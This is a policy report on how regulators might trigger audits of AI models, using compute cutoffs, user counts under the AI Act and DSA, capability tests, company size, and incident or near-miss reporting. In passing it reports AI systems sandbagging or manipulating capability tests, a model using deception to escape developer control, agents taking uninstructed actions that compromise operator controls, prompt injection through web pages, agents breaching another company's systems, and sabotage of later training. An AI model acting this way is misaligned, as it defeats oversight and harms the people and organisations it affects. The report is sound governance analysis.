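As of mid-2025, the date of the newest entries in its list, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) had best estimates above 10^26. Eight of the 33 had no figure, since many developers no longer publish the details. The count of 33 is therefore a minimum, and Bertuzzi's April 2026 report suggests that the number of models above 10^25 has grown a good deal since.

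| Cutoff | Forecast | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (range 10 to 80) |
| 10^26 | 2030 | More than 200 (range 61 to 528) |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |

The forecasts for 10^26 come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the forecast for 10^25 comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The "handful" in the Mondaq briefing from July 2026 suggests the low end of the first range is more accurate, at least for models whose compute outsiders can estimate. Epoch AI counts only well-known models and treats all versions built on one pre-training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

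Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute can be almost useless for planning. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

### Raising or lowering the cutoff

Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raise the cutoff to 10^26 and review it twice a year. They argue that a cutoff of 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The reviews would consider the number of models caught, recent improvements in models and gains in efficiency.

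They considered a cutoff that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would keep up with the frontier without meetings to revise it, but developers would find it harder to plan, and a leading company could shift the cutoff by choosing what to disclose. They prefer a permanent expert body that follows the field between reviews.

As training becomes more efficient, a compute cutoff has to fall to keep catching models with the same abilities, but a lower cutoff may cover more models than an authority can audit. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today to become good enough at hacking to worry a regulator, and better methods cut that requirement to a third each year. By the end of 2028 the requirement would be about 10^25, so a cutoff meant to catch every model with this ability would have to fall tenfold. But on the forecast above,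 103 to 306 models will be over 10^25 by then. An authority that can examine 20 models a year would need a much higher cutoff, and most models with the hacking ability would fall below it.

No single number solves this, so the regulator has to decide what the cutoff is for. Erben and colleagues prioritize frontier models and would lower the cutoff only as a last resort, using other rules for abilities that have spread to cheaper models. Heim and Koessler offer some support for this approach. People can build defenses against a dangerous ability once it is familiar, so the tenth model to have it may be less of a threat than the first. The case for a lower cutoff is stronger if defenses don't keep up.

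For some harms, lowering the cutoff would not work. Puri found that ordinary uses of AI, such as spam detection and protein structure prediction, need more computing power than the fraud and disinformation campaigns in the study. Any limit low enough to stop those campaigns would also restrict a lot of harmless work.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also objects to raising the cutoff. It argues that a fixed cutoff will eventually cover much of the industry, but one that rises with the frontier will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Missing those smaller developers is a real drawback of raising the cutoff. The fact that large companies already test their models is a weaker argument against audits, because independent auditors should check those tests as part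 of their work.

A regulator who wants the cutoff to follow the frontier will have to raise it quickly. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four to five times a year, doubling about every six months. At that rate, a cutoff that was right at 10^26 in mid-2025 would need to be close to 10^27 by the end of 2026. The Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which matter most for capable models below the cutoff.

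## Number of users and volume of use as triggers

A model's training compute doesn't depend on how many people use it, but the harm it causes in everyday use does. If the rate of harm per use stays constant, that harm doubles when use doubles. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation per million will do so about 10 times in a month with 10 million conversations and about 20 times in a month with 20 million.

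More generally, the expected harm H from a system is

**H = U × q × s**

where U is the number of uses, q is the chance that a single use causes harm, and s is the average loss when one does. A trigger based on use measures only U. That can work well when systems differ enormously in size. An app with 1,000 users would have to be 100,000 times as dangerous per user as an app with 100 million to do as much damage. Near the cutoff it works less well. Between a service with 40 million users and one with 50 million, a modest difference in q or s can easily outweigh the difference in size.

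The average loss depends largely on what people use the system for. A drug dose invented by a chatbot can kill someone, whereas an invented film title wastes a minute of their time. The chance of harm also depends on who the users are, since a flattering reply that is harmless to an accountant may be dangerous for a teenager in a crisis. Supervision matters too, because a person can ignore a bad answer, but an AI agent with access to a bank account can send money before anyone checks.

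Some harms also grow faster than use. If a biased chatbot changes one vote for every 1,000 users, it changes 10 votes in a country where it has 10,000 users and 20,000 votes where it has 20 million. Ten votes would rarely matter, but 20,000 could decide a close election.

### What to count

Suppose one app has 50 million monthly users who send 10 requests each, and another has 5 million who send 400 each. The first has ten times as many users, but the second handles four times as many requests. The second app is probably worse if the harm comes from individual bad answers, while the first is probably worse if the harm comes from giving many people the same slanted view.

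| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | People who use the system in a given month | How much each person uses it, and for what |
| Registered business users | Organizations with an account | Their size, and everyone who uses the model privately |
| Requests or tokens | The volume of use | How many people are behind it, and how serious each request is |
| Agent-hours | The time AI agents spend working, including inside the developer | What the agents may do, and how closely anyone watches them |
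| High-stakes decisions | Decisions about loans, diagnoses, jobs and so on that the system makes or shapes | Harms from casual use, such as emotional dependence |

A cutoff in tokens would also soon catch services whose use hadn't grown, because a model that reasons at length before it answers can use many times as many tokens as an older model for the same question. A cutoff in agent-hours could miss growth in use, because a faster agent does more in an hour.

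The number of high-stakes decisions is probably the closest of the five measures to harm, since it takes some account of s. But someone has to define "high-stakes", and a loose definition could cover almost any business, as the Texas bill on AI decisions nearly did. The bank or hospital making the decisions is also more likely than the model's developer to know how many there are. The number of monthly users is a cruder measure, but companies usually have it already.

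### A proposal for measuring reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) works out in detail how the EU could count a model's users. Like the compute study by Erben and colleagues, it was written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model, for example by typing a prompt or uploading a document. Reading an article that an AI wrote doesn't count, because then every internet user would be within reach of the major models and the number would be useless. The drawback is that the definition also leaves out people whose loan applications a model rejects.

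Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A model that tends to argue against AI regulation, or that repeats stereotypes in its stories, has a tiny effect on each user, and these effects add up to something serious only when millions of people use it. The model need not be near the frontier. Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, so these risks are likely less severe than those from frontier capabilities. They also think harms from reach are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely catastrophes from frontier capabilities are.

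The proposed metric is the number of registered users who send more than N requests to a specific model within a time T. The suggested T is one month. N should be higher than 1, to leave out people who try the model once, but low enough to include casual users. For websites that don't require registration, the metric would use the number of IP addresses instead, which is a little less accurate because one person may use several.

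The choice of N can determine whether a model crosses the cutoff. If 6 million people use a model in a month and 4 million of them send only one request, its reach is 6 million when everyone counts and 2 million when only people who send more than one request count (N = 1).

Röttger and colleagues reject public information such as downloads, search volume, academic citations and news coverage, although it would be easier to use, because it measures popularity. None of it shows how many people in the EU used a model last month or whether the number has since fallen. Closed models have no downloads to count, and a company could inflate mentions on social media. Surveys fail because most people know that they use ChatGPT, but not which version of which model answers them. A large monthly survey in every EU country would also be expensive.

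Companies' own records count too few users when other software connects to a model through an API (application programming interface). If an app with 500,000 users sends their questions to the model, the API's operator may see only one customer. Röttger and colleagues say the undercount is hard to quantify and sometimes substantial.

Their reporting scheme is meant to correct for this. Every organization that makes a model available would count its users, whether it built the model, hosts someone else's or runs one for its own employees. Those above a reporting threshold, probably some thousands of users, would send the authority a monthly spreadsheet with a user count for each model. The authority would add up the counts for each model and compare the total with a second, much higher threshold, probably in the millions. The app with 500,000 users would file its own report, so its users would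 no longer be counted as one API account. Röttger and colleagues expect hundreds of organizations to report. Because nobody knows the true distribution of users yet, they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the EU to demand such reports.

This scheme would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect that to matter little. Small apps could be a bigger problem. Suppose the reporting threshold is 5,000 users, and 2,000 apps with 4,000 users each run on the same model. Together the apps may have 8 million users, but no app has to report, so the authority sees only the API operator's 2,000 customers. The undercount will be small if a few large companies serve most users, as Röttger and colleagues expect.

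A reach trigger also needs duties suited to the risks of wide use. Röttger and colleagues examined the draft code of practice that spells out the AI Act's duties for the riskiest models. The draft concentrates on dangerous capabilities and treats discrimination and risks to democracy as secondary, though they think most of its duties are general enough to cover bias as well. Even so, a company whose popular but mediocre model crossed the cutoff might spend much of its effort on preventing theft of the model.

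### Ten thousand businesses or 45 million people

Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission must already consider reach before it designates a model below the compute cutoff. One criterion is a high impact on the EU's internal market due to reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

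This presumption is much weaker than the one for compute, because a provider with 10,000 business customers has met only one of several criteria. A business with five employees also counts as much as one with 50,000.

Reach alone may not be enough to classify a model as presenting systemic risks. Under Recital 111, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact due to its reach. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider of a popular but weak model could argue that the model lacks these capabilities, and the provider might win, because recitals aren't binding.

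The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, uses number of users as an audit trigger. A service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, becomes a "very large" platform or search engine once the Commission designates it. Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, then requires the company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. According to Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, the cutoff is based on the reasoning that a service's number of users determines the risk it poses to society.

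Amazon challenged this reasoning in court, arguing that online marketplaces don't create the kind of risk that social networks do, and lost in November 2025. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, reads the judgment as placing decisive weight on reach, scale and disproportionate effects on society. The judges held that the cutoff of 45 million users was within the legislature's discretion and neither arbitrary nor manifestly unsuitable, according to Éditions Francis Lefebvre's *Le Tribunal de l'UE valide les dispositions du DSA*. A cutoff can meet that standard without evidence that it predicts harm.

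On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, based on a count of 159.1 million monthly users. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes the designation as a first for an AI chatbot. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the count includes only people who use ChatGPT to search the web, a fraction of its users. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may also have to assess the chat function, as a system related to the search engine, but this is unsettled. Whether the chat function is included matters a great deal for an audit, because emotional dependence is much more likely to come from long conversations than from web searches.

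### Disputes over the count

Counting users toward a 45 million threshold has turned out to be hard. Garot explains that the EU's General Court counts anyone who sees content on a platform as an active user, even if they never register, click or buy anything. Companies may leave out accidental visits, and the minimum length of a visit ranges from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. They should also avoid counting the same person twice, but should do so without tracking people, which is difficult.

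The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods and those of other sellers, and only the second activity makes it an online platform. Zalando estimated from its sales that about 30 million people a month had seen other sellers' goods. The European Commission counted all visitors to the site, more than 83 million. The General Court accepted the higher figure because Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen only its own products (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal*, 2025). Zalando has appealed. It now reports 26.8 million users for other sellers' content, well below the cutoff, but remains on the Commission's list of designated services.

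Stripchat, a live-video site, reported about 31 million users. It had removed duplicate visitors and then subtracted another 49% to exclude people who left after one page. The Commission objected that removing duplicates had already excluded most of those people. It reversed the 49% subtraction and arrived at about 62 million. Stripchat later recalculated the figure as 37 million. In October 2026 the European General Court held that this correction came too late to affect the designation, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026).

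By then the Commission had ended Stripchat's designation, as it must once a service has spent a full year below the cutoff. It did so in May 2025 and opened formal proceedings against the site the same day, so it evidently still had concerns despite the smaller audience.

In both cases, two defensible methods gave figures that differed by a factor of 2 or more. The two methods for estimating training compute differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, though this comparison somewhat overstates the discrepancies in user counts, because only disputed counts end up in court. A much smaller discrepancy could matter for LinkedIn, which reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits by people who aren't logged in.

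The court in effect prefers designating a service wrongly to missing one that qualifies. It tolerates overcounting because designation depends only on whether a service has more than 45 million users, but it regards undercounting as contrary to the law's aims.

An official counting method would prevent many of these disputes. In two cases about the fees that Meta and TikTok pay for their supervision, the General Court ruled that the Commission must adopt a single method by delegated act within a year. The Commission appealed, and Legal 500 reported in November 2026 that the Commission still hadn't adopted a method for designations. Brandstätter notes in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (2026) that the method could decide whether smaller and hybrid services cross the cutoff. These services are likely to include AI products that combine chat, search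 and other functions.

### What the audits have found

The first 19 audit reports came out at the end of 2024, and all except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to the Dutch magazine Compact (2026). In 2025 the audits covered 23 services, 19 of which received negative opinions.

The Act doesn't require audits of smaller services, so nobody knows whether they would have done any better, or whether the cutoff picks out badly run services. An auditor who checks companies against dozens of obligations will find at least one breach at almost all of them, and a breach isn't the same as harm. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some of the audit reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves.

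The company also chooses its auditor. X, the social network, first hired FTI Consulting, which gave it negative opinions on matters that the Commission was investigating. X then replaced the firm (DSA Observatory, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). The Commission has since fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million. Audits can support such cases, but the Commission based the fines on its own findings.

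Most of the user counts on the Commission's list come from the companies themselves. Zornetta (2026) writes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that people often question the reliability of platforms' data and have long called for ways to verify it. The yearly audit could help, since it covers the duty to publish a user count. But a company that undercounts its users and reports fewer than 45 million is not audited.

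### Use that appears late or not at all

Even an accurate user count covers a period that has already ended, and the audit it triggers can come much later. ChatGPT's search function had 11.2 million monthly users in the EU in October 2024 and an average of 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The average rose to 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. The Commission designated ChatGPT eleven months after that period ended, and ChatGPT's new duties start in January 2027. By the six months to September 2026, the average had reached 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. Companies have to publish their audit reports only from the second year of their duties, as the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and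 audit implementation reports* explains. The public probably won't see an audit of ChatGPT before 2028, more than two years after it passed the cutoff.

Averaging adds to the delay. If a service has 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and then 80 million users over six months, its average is 40 million, which is still below the cutoff even though its current number of users is nearly twice the cutoff.

A regulator can avoid part of this delay by counting a product's users instead of a model's. The Digital Services Act does this, so ChatGPT stays designated when OpenAI replaces the model behind it. Under Röttger and colleagues' scheme, each new model's user count starts at zero, even if its developer plans to switch 100 million people to it overnight. The authority could instead use the product's current user count to forecast how many people will use any model the company is about to put into it. This wouldn't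 reduce the delay for a new product that suddenly becomes popular.

Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to count. Röttger and colleagues would get figures from companies that host such models for others, but exclude individuals who run one only for themselves, a group they expect to be too small to affect a cutoff in the millions. This approach is reasonable for harms like bias, which need a large audience, but it doesn't help against misuse such as the fraud campaigns that Puri studied, because a criminal with a private server won't report monthly usage to the authority.

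Models that a developer uses only internally have almost no reach by any definition. Röttger and colleagues would count employees as users, but even an AI company with 5,000 employees would be far below a cutoff of a million users. The volume of use can still be large. If the company runs 10,000 agents around the clock, they work 240,000 agent-hours a day, as much as 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during this kind of internal use. A cutoff in agent-hours could alert a regulator to such a company, but the regulator would depend on the developer for the figure and would still have to find out what the agents were allowed to do.

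## Capability tests, company size and incidents as triggers

A regulator can test what models can do and audit every model that scores above a cutoff. Training compute and the number of users indicate a model's abilities only indirectly. With a capability test, a small model that learned from a large one, or a model that improved greatly in post-training, is audited if it scores high enough, even if it took little compute to train. The main difficulties are choosing the tests and knowing when to trust the scores.

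### One score from many benchmarks

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the Commission needs a way to identify these models. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues propose combining several benchmarks into one score. The Joint Research Centre published their proposal alongside its studies on compute and reach.

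The method starts with a table of existing models and their benchmark scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number can capture much of what the table contains. If a model has scores x₁ to xₖ on k benchmarks, its combined score is

**S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ**

Principal component analysis finds the weights w that make S vary most across models when the squared weights must sum to 1. Without that limit, larger weights would always increase the variation. In the simplest version, a benchmark on which every model scores about the same gets almost no weight, because it doesn't help tell models apart.

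The authority then picks a reference model, whose score becomes the cutoff. This example uses benchmarks the proposal names, but the weights and scores are invented. The weights sum to 1 to make the result easy to read.

| Benchmark | Weight | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) | 0.30 | 80 | 84 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 0.35 | 60 | 76 |
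| MATH level 5 (hard mathematics problems) | 0.25 | 90 | 88 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 0.10 | 90 | 92 |
| Combined score | | 76.5 | 83.0 |

The new model is slightly worse at mathematics but is above the cutoff overall, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

Brundage and colleagues point out that a system trained on certain kinds of data could have dangerous abilities in one area and still do poorly on general benchmarks. For example, a model that is strong on viruses but weak on other subjects might score 30 in the table above. They suggest that a trigger could have separate cutoffs for specific risks, and that meeting any one of them would be enough to trigger an audit.

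### Within a year of the best

Brundage and colleagues' own definition of frontier AI also depends on benchmarks, but it doesn't require a reference model. It covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has a similar definition that covers only models. Including systems matters because a developer can add tools to an old model and bring the resulting product back within a year of the state of the art.

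This cutoff moves automatically, but how much it covers depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the best system scores 100 on some index. If the best system a year ago scored 60, every system scoring 60 or more is frontier AI. If it scored 95, a system scoring 90 falls outside the definition, even though it is nearly as capable as the leader. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A model can also drop out of the definition because others have improved, although it is as dangerous as before.

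They chose performance because compute and spending are supposed to be proxies for it. But they concede that those cruder measures are easier to administer and explain, and make it easier for companies to predict whether they will be covered.

### Low scores and saturated benchmarks

A high score on a capability test is good evidence of an ability, unless the model saw the answers during training, but a low score may only mean that the tester didn't try very hard. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test computer on each attempt, and the trigger applies to models that break into more than half of the computers. A tester who allows one attempt per computer will record a success rate of about 10%. A tester who allows 20 independent attempts will record about 88% (1 − 0.9^20), which puts the same model above the cutoff. An attacker can usually try more than once, so the second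 test is probably closer to the real risk.

Some low scores may be deliberate. Hobbhahn and colleagues include measures to stop companies from underperforming on purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, also warns that AI itself "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A capability trigger therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and who runs the test.

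Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI's o1 had already scored 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, leaving later models only 5 points to improve. This matters little for a fixed cutoff, since a model that scores 97% is clearly above a cutoff of 80%. But it's a serious problem for a trigger meant to pick out the leading models, because every new model passes and the scores can't be used to rank them. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating their method every six months, with a group of experts overseeing the choice of benchmarks. Each time harder tests replace old ones, the authority has to run the reference model again, because scores on the old and new tests aren't comparable.

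### The secret cutoff in Executive Order 14409

The US government also has a capability cutoff, but it is classified. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". The process must include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

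A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, so formally the trigger doesn't make an examination compulsory. Developers may still face considerable pressure to take part. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the labs probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She notes that while officials were developing the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

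The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would focus on the best American models and exempt cheaper ones.

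There are decent reasons for some secrecy. It keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. A developer could also train a model to fail a published test. But Hickok objects that small companies and outside researchers can't learn what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and open-source developers were largely left out.

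De Mooy suggests a compromise based on export controls, under which the government has long published cutoffs, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The government could keep its cyber tests secret and publish a simpler compute or capability screen so developers know whether to expect a review. The screen would need its own measure, because a secret test's pass mark is little help to developers who can't calculate their models' scores.

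Nobody outside the government can test a secret cutoff, either, because comparing harm above and below it requires knowing which models are on each side. Other public evidence on capabilities may be shrinking too. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's AI evaluators were told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

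### Triggers based on forecasts

Capability tests require an existing model, but Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet on a forecast alone. One way to meet it is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities will improve at twice the normal rate, which the policy defines as two years' progress in one. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research, rather than new staff or more chips, accounts for much of the doubling. For example, if compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so two years' progress in one would mean growth of about 81 times (9 × 9).

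In a securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier, Anthropic had published a document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the filing was about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

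A forecast gives more time to act than a trend in benchmark scores, which shows faster progress only after researchers have built the faster-improving models. A rule that waits for the trend may therefore trigger an audit too late. The measured trend was also inconclusive. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below the threshold, a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. METR's later estimate for October was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* When the range is that wide, even good data can't show whether the company is above or below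 the threshold.

The main weakness of a forecast is that outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions included forecasts for future models, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't give the expected acceleration or a date. Anthropic's forecast brought it more duties, but a company that wanted fewer could predict slower progress, and no outsider could contradict it.

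Anthropic's threshold works partly as an audit trigger. The company's plan for this stage includes risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. A separate clause requires a full external review whenever a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. It isn't clear whether that clause applies when the company meets the threshold by forecast and no existing model has crossed it. A legislator who copied this trigger would have to tie the audit to the company's forecast, because the model that justifies the audit may not exist yet.

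### Revenue and research spending

A trigger based on company size requires no tests or forecasts. The regulator checks revenue or research spending in the company's accounts and audits the company for as long as the figure stays above the cutoff. The company knows whether it will be audited before it trains anything, and updating a model doesn't change that. The trigger also covers models that the company never releases. An audit of the whole company would also fill a gap. Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessments still focus mostly on models, and they know of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

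But a compute trigger can also lead to such an audit, as it does in Illinois. The case for using company size as the trigger therefore depends on whether the biggest companies are also the most likely to build dangerous models.

Revenue is the weaker sign because it measures sales. A startup could spend $2 billion of its investors' money on a powerful model before selling anything, and a revenue cutoff would miss it. The three state laws would also be late to cover a fast-growing company, because they use revenue from the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 would not count as "large" until January 2029.

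Research spending is a more relevant measure, because companies pay for experiments and training before a model is finished. But the California Report's objection that small firms can build very influential models is hard to answer here. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample cutoff is $1 billion a year. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a training run of 10^26 operations, a developer could in theory pay for 14 such runs a year and stay below the cutoff. The actual number would be lower because the developer must also pay for salaries and failed experiments, but one or two runs a year seem easily affordable. That number will rise as compute gets cheaper unless the cutoff falls.

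A spending trigger also needs an agreed definition of AI research. Otherwise a company could avoid the trigger by recording some of its research costs as product development or moving them to an affiliate. The state laws guard against the use of affiliates by adding their revenue to the developer's.

Size also reveals nothing about how careful a company is, and two developers with identical budgets could run very different risks.

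### Incidents and near misses

An incident can also trigger an audit. Under the simplest rule, an independent auditor examines an AI system and the company behind it whenever the system contributes to harm. This rule doesn't require guessing which systems are dangerous, and the auditor knows where to start looking.

An incident trigger acts only after the first harm, which matters less when harm accumulates gradually. If a chatbot seriously harms 1,000 people a year at a steady rate, ten cases will occur in the first four days. An audit ordered after the tenth could still prevent most of that year's harm if someone noticed those cases quickly. If the harm is a single catastrophe, an audit comes too late to prevent it, though it may help other companies avoid another.

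Illinois requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Mondaq's summary of the law, these incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) and a model's use of deception to escape its developer's control in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Both can occur before anyone is hurt, so some reports should come before any harm. However, a report doesn't trigger an earlier audit, because the audits are annual.

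Near misses offer an earlier warning if someone defines them clearly. In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance on "SI control incidents", where SI stands for superintelligence. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. A "near-miss" is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A control incident need not harm anyone, so many would be near misses in the ordinary sense.

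A trigger that used this definition would miss much misuse, because the guidance treats an action as instructed even if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. Sharing these events with the government is also voluntary under the guidance, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, but the guidance advises companies to have independent auditors assess their controls.

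If every report led to an audit, companies would have a reason not to report. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, a hidden near miss has a one in ten chance of being discovered, and the fine for hiding it is $1 million. Reporting then costs the company $2 million, while hiding costs $100,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $20 million for reporting to be cheaper. Brundage and colleagues warn that media backlash could also lead developers to obscure safety information and assessors to soften their conclusions.

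Such a trigger would also punish good monitoring, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more near misses than one that doesn't, and would be audited more often as a result. One way to reduce both problems is to audit on a fixed schedule, so that a report adds little to the burden, and to order an extra audit when the regulator learns that a company failed to report a serious near miss. The regulator would have to learn of such cases from someone other than the company. Illinois lets the public report incidents and protects employees who raise safety concerns.

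### Modified models and new settings

An audit can go out of date without any incident, because developers keep changing their products. Illinois requires a new transparency report before a developer deploys a "substantially" modified model, but the law doesn't define the word. A regulator could define it by the amount of additional training compute, which is easy to state but would miss a small amount of training that greatly changes the model's behavior. A Joint Research Centre study that the European Commission published in October 2025 proposes a framework for treating a modified model as new when its behavior changes. This is closer to what an auditor cares about, but it requires testing the model after each change.

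Brundage and colleagues don't think outsiders can review every change in depth. They would use automated checks for the parts that change quickly, such as tools that detect when the model behind an API has changed. Full reviews would follow major releases and serious incidents, while things that change slowly, such as governance, would get a thorough audit at regular intervals. Each audit finding would list its assumptions and lapse when one of them stopped being true. If an auditor approved an agent on the assumption that it couldn't make payments, connecting it to a bank account would require another review.

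A model can also become more dangerous without changing, when people put it to a new use. One threshold in Anthropic's policy depends partly on use. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects systems to meet these conditions first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of later models, and later perhaps in governments.

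A law could list settings, such as power grids and hospitals, in which an AI system needs an audit before deployment. Unlike an incident trigger, this rule could trigger an audit before anyone is harmed. But a developer may not know that a hospital has bought its model through another company's software, so the hospital would have to notify the regulator too.

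## Building a record of harms to test against

To find out whether any of these triggers picks out harmful systems, a regulator needs four kinds of data:

- a list of all systems the trigger could have flagged, including those that never hurt anyone
- the measure's value for each system before the harm
- the harms each system caused
- each system's exposure, meaning the amount of use during which harm could have occurred

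Incident databases record some of the harms AI systems cause but not the uses that cause none, so they can easily mislead when used alone. Suppose a database lists 50 serious incidents, and models above the EU's compute cutoff caused 40 of them. If those models also account for 80% of all use, they cause no more of these incidents per use than the models below the cutoff, and the 40 incidents are weaker evidence for the cutoff than they seem.

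The date of each measurement matters because a trigger can use only information the regulator had at the time. If an app had 2 million users when it first caused harm and 60 million a year later, the test should use 2 million.

Epoch AI already keeps a partial list of systems, a database of more than 3,700 models with estimates of training compute for many of them. But it leaves out the apps that other companies build on these models, where many harms arise.

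### Three databases

The founders of the AI Incident Database took their idea from aviation, where specialists investigate accidents and publish what they learn. The AI database has no investigators, but anyone can submit a news report through a web form. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives a count of 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. The database's definition of an incident covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. The database therefore mixes alleged harms with near misses, and anyone testing audit triggers against it has to separate them.

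Stanford's AI Index publishes the database's yearly totals. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that they rose from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The totals aren't final, because the database's editors keep adding incidents to past years.

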